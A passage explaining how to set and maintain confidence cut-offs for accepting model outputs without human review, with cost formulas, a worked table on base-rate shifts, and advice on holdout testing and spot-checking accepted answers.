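If a review costs $5, the cut-off is 95% when an error costs $100 and 75% when an error costs $20. If a review costs as much as an error, reviewing never saves money.

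Reviewers miss some errors, which makes reviews less valuable. If they catch a share d of the errors, the cut-off becomes 1 − R / (d · E). If a review costs $5, an error costs $100 and reviewers catch 70% of errors, the cut-off falls from 95% to 93%.

The grader from the base-rate example shows what happens when the cut-off depends on an old probability. With $5 reviews and $20 errors, a pass that means 84% is above the 75% cut-off, so the team accepts everything that passes and reviews the rest. The table gives the cost per 100 outputs when reviewers catch every error:

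| Policy | 70% correct | 30% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $600 | $1,400 |
| Review everything | $500 | $500 |
| Accept passes, review the rest | $365 | $785 |

Using the grader saves $135 at the old base rate and loses $285 at the new one, even though its error rates are the same in both cases. At $100 per error, the grader would save nothing even at the old base rate, because 84% is below the 95% cut-off.

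Alves and Vermeersch instead set their cut-offs by the average accuracy of the accepted answers, and suggest a higher target when mistakes are harder to reverse. But a high average can include answers that aren't worth accepting. Suppose 80 answers each have a 99% chance of being right and another 20 each have a 79% chance, for an average of 95%. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $50, an answer is worth accepting without review only if its chance of being right is above 90%. Accepting the weaker 20 would cost an expected $210 in errors, while reviewing them would cost $100.

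A cut-off also needs testing on outputs that weren't used to choose it. One of the text-only models had a cut-off chosen for 97% accuracy but reached only 94.2% on new answers, so its error rate was almost twice the intended 3%. To be 95% sure that at least 95% of accepted outputs are correct, a team has to check 59 of them at random and find no errors, or 93 and find at most one.

Reviewers have to repeat the check because the base rate can change without any visible sign. If they review only the outputs below the cut-off, they get no new labels for the accepted outputs and miss the mistakes among them. Alves and Vermeersch therefore recommend also reviewing a fraction of the high-confidence answers, to detect changes in the base rate and to provide labels for retraining.
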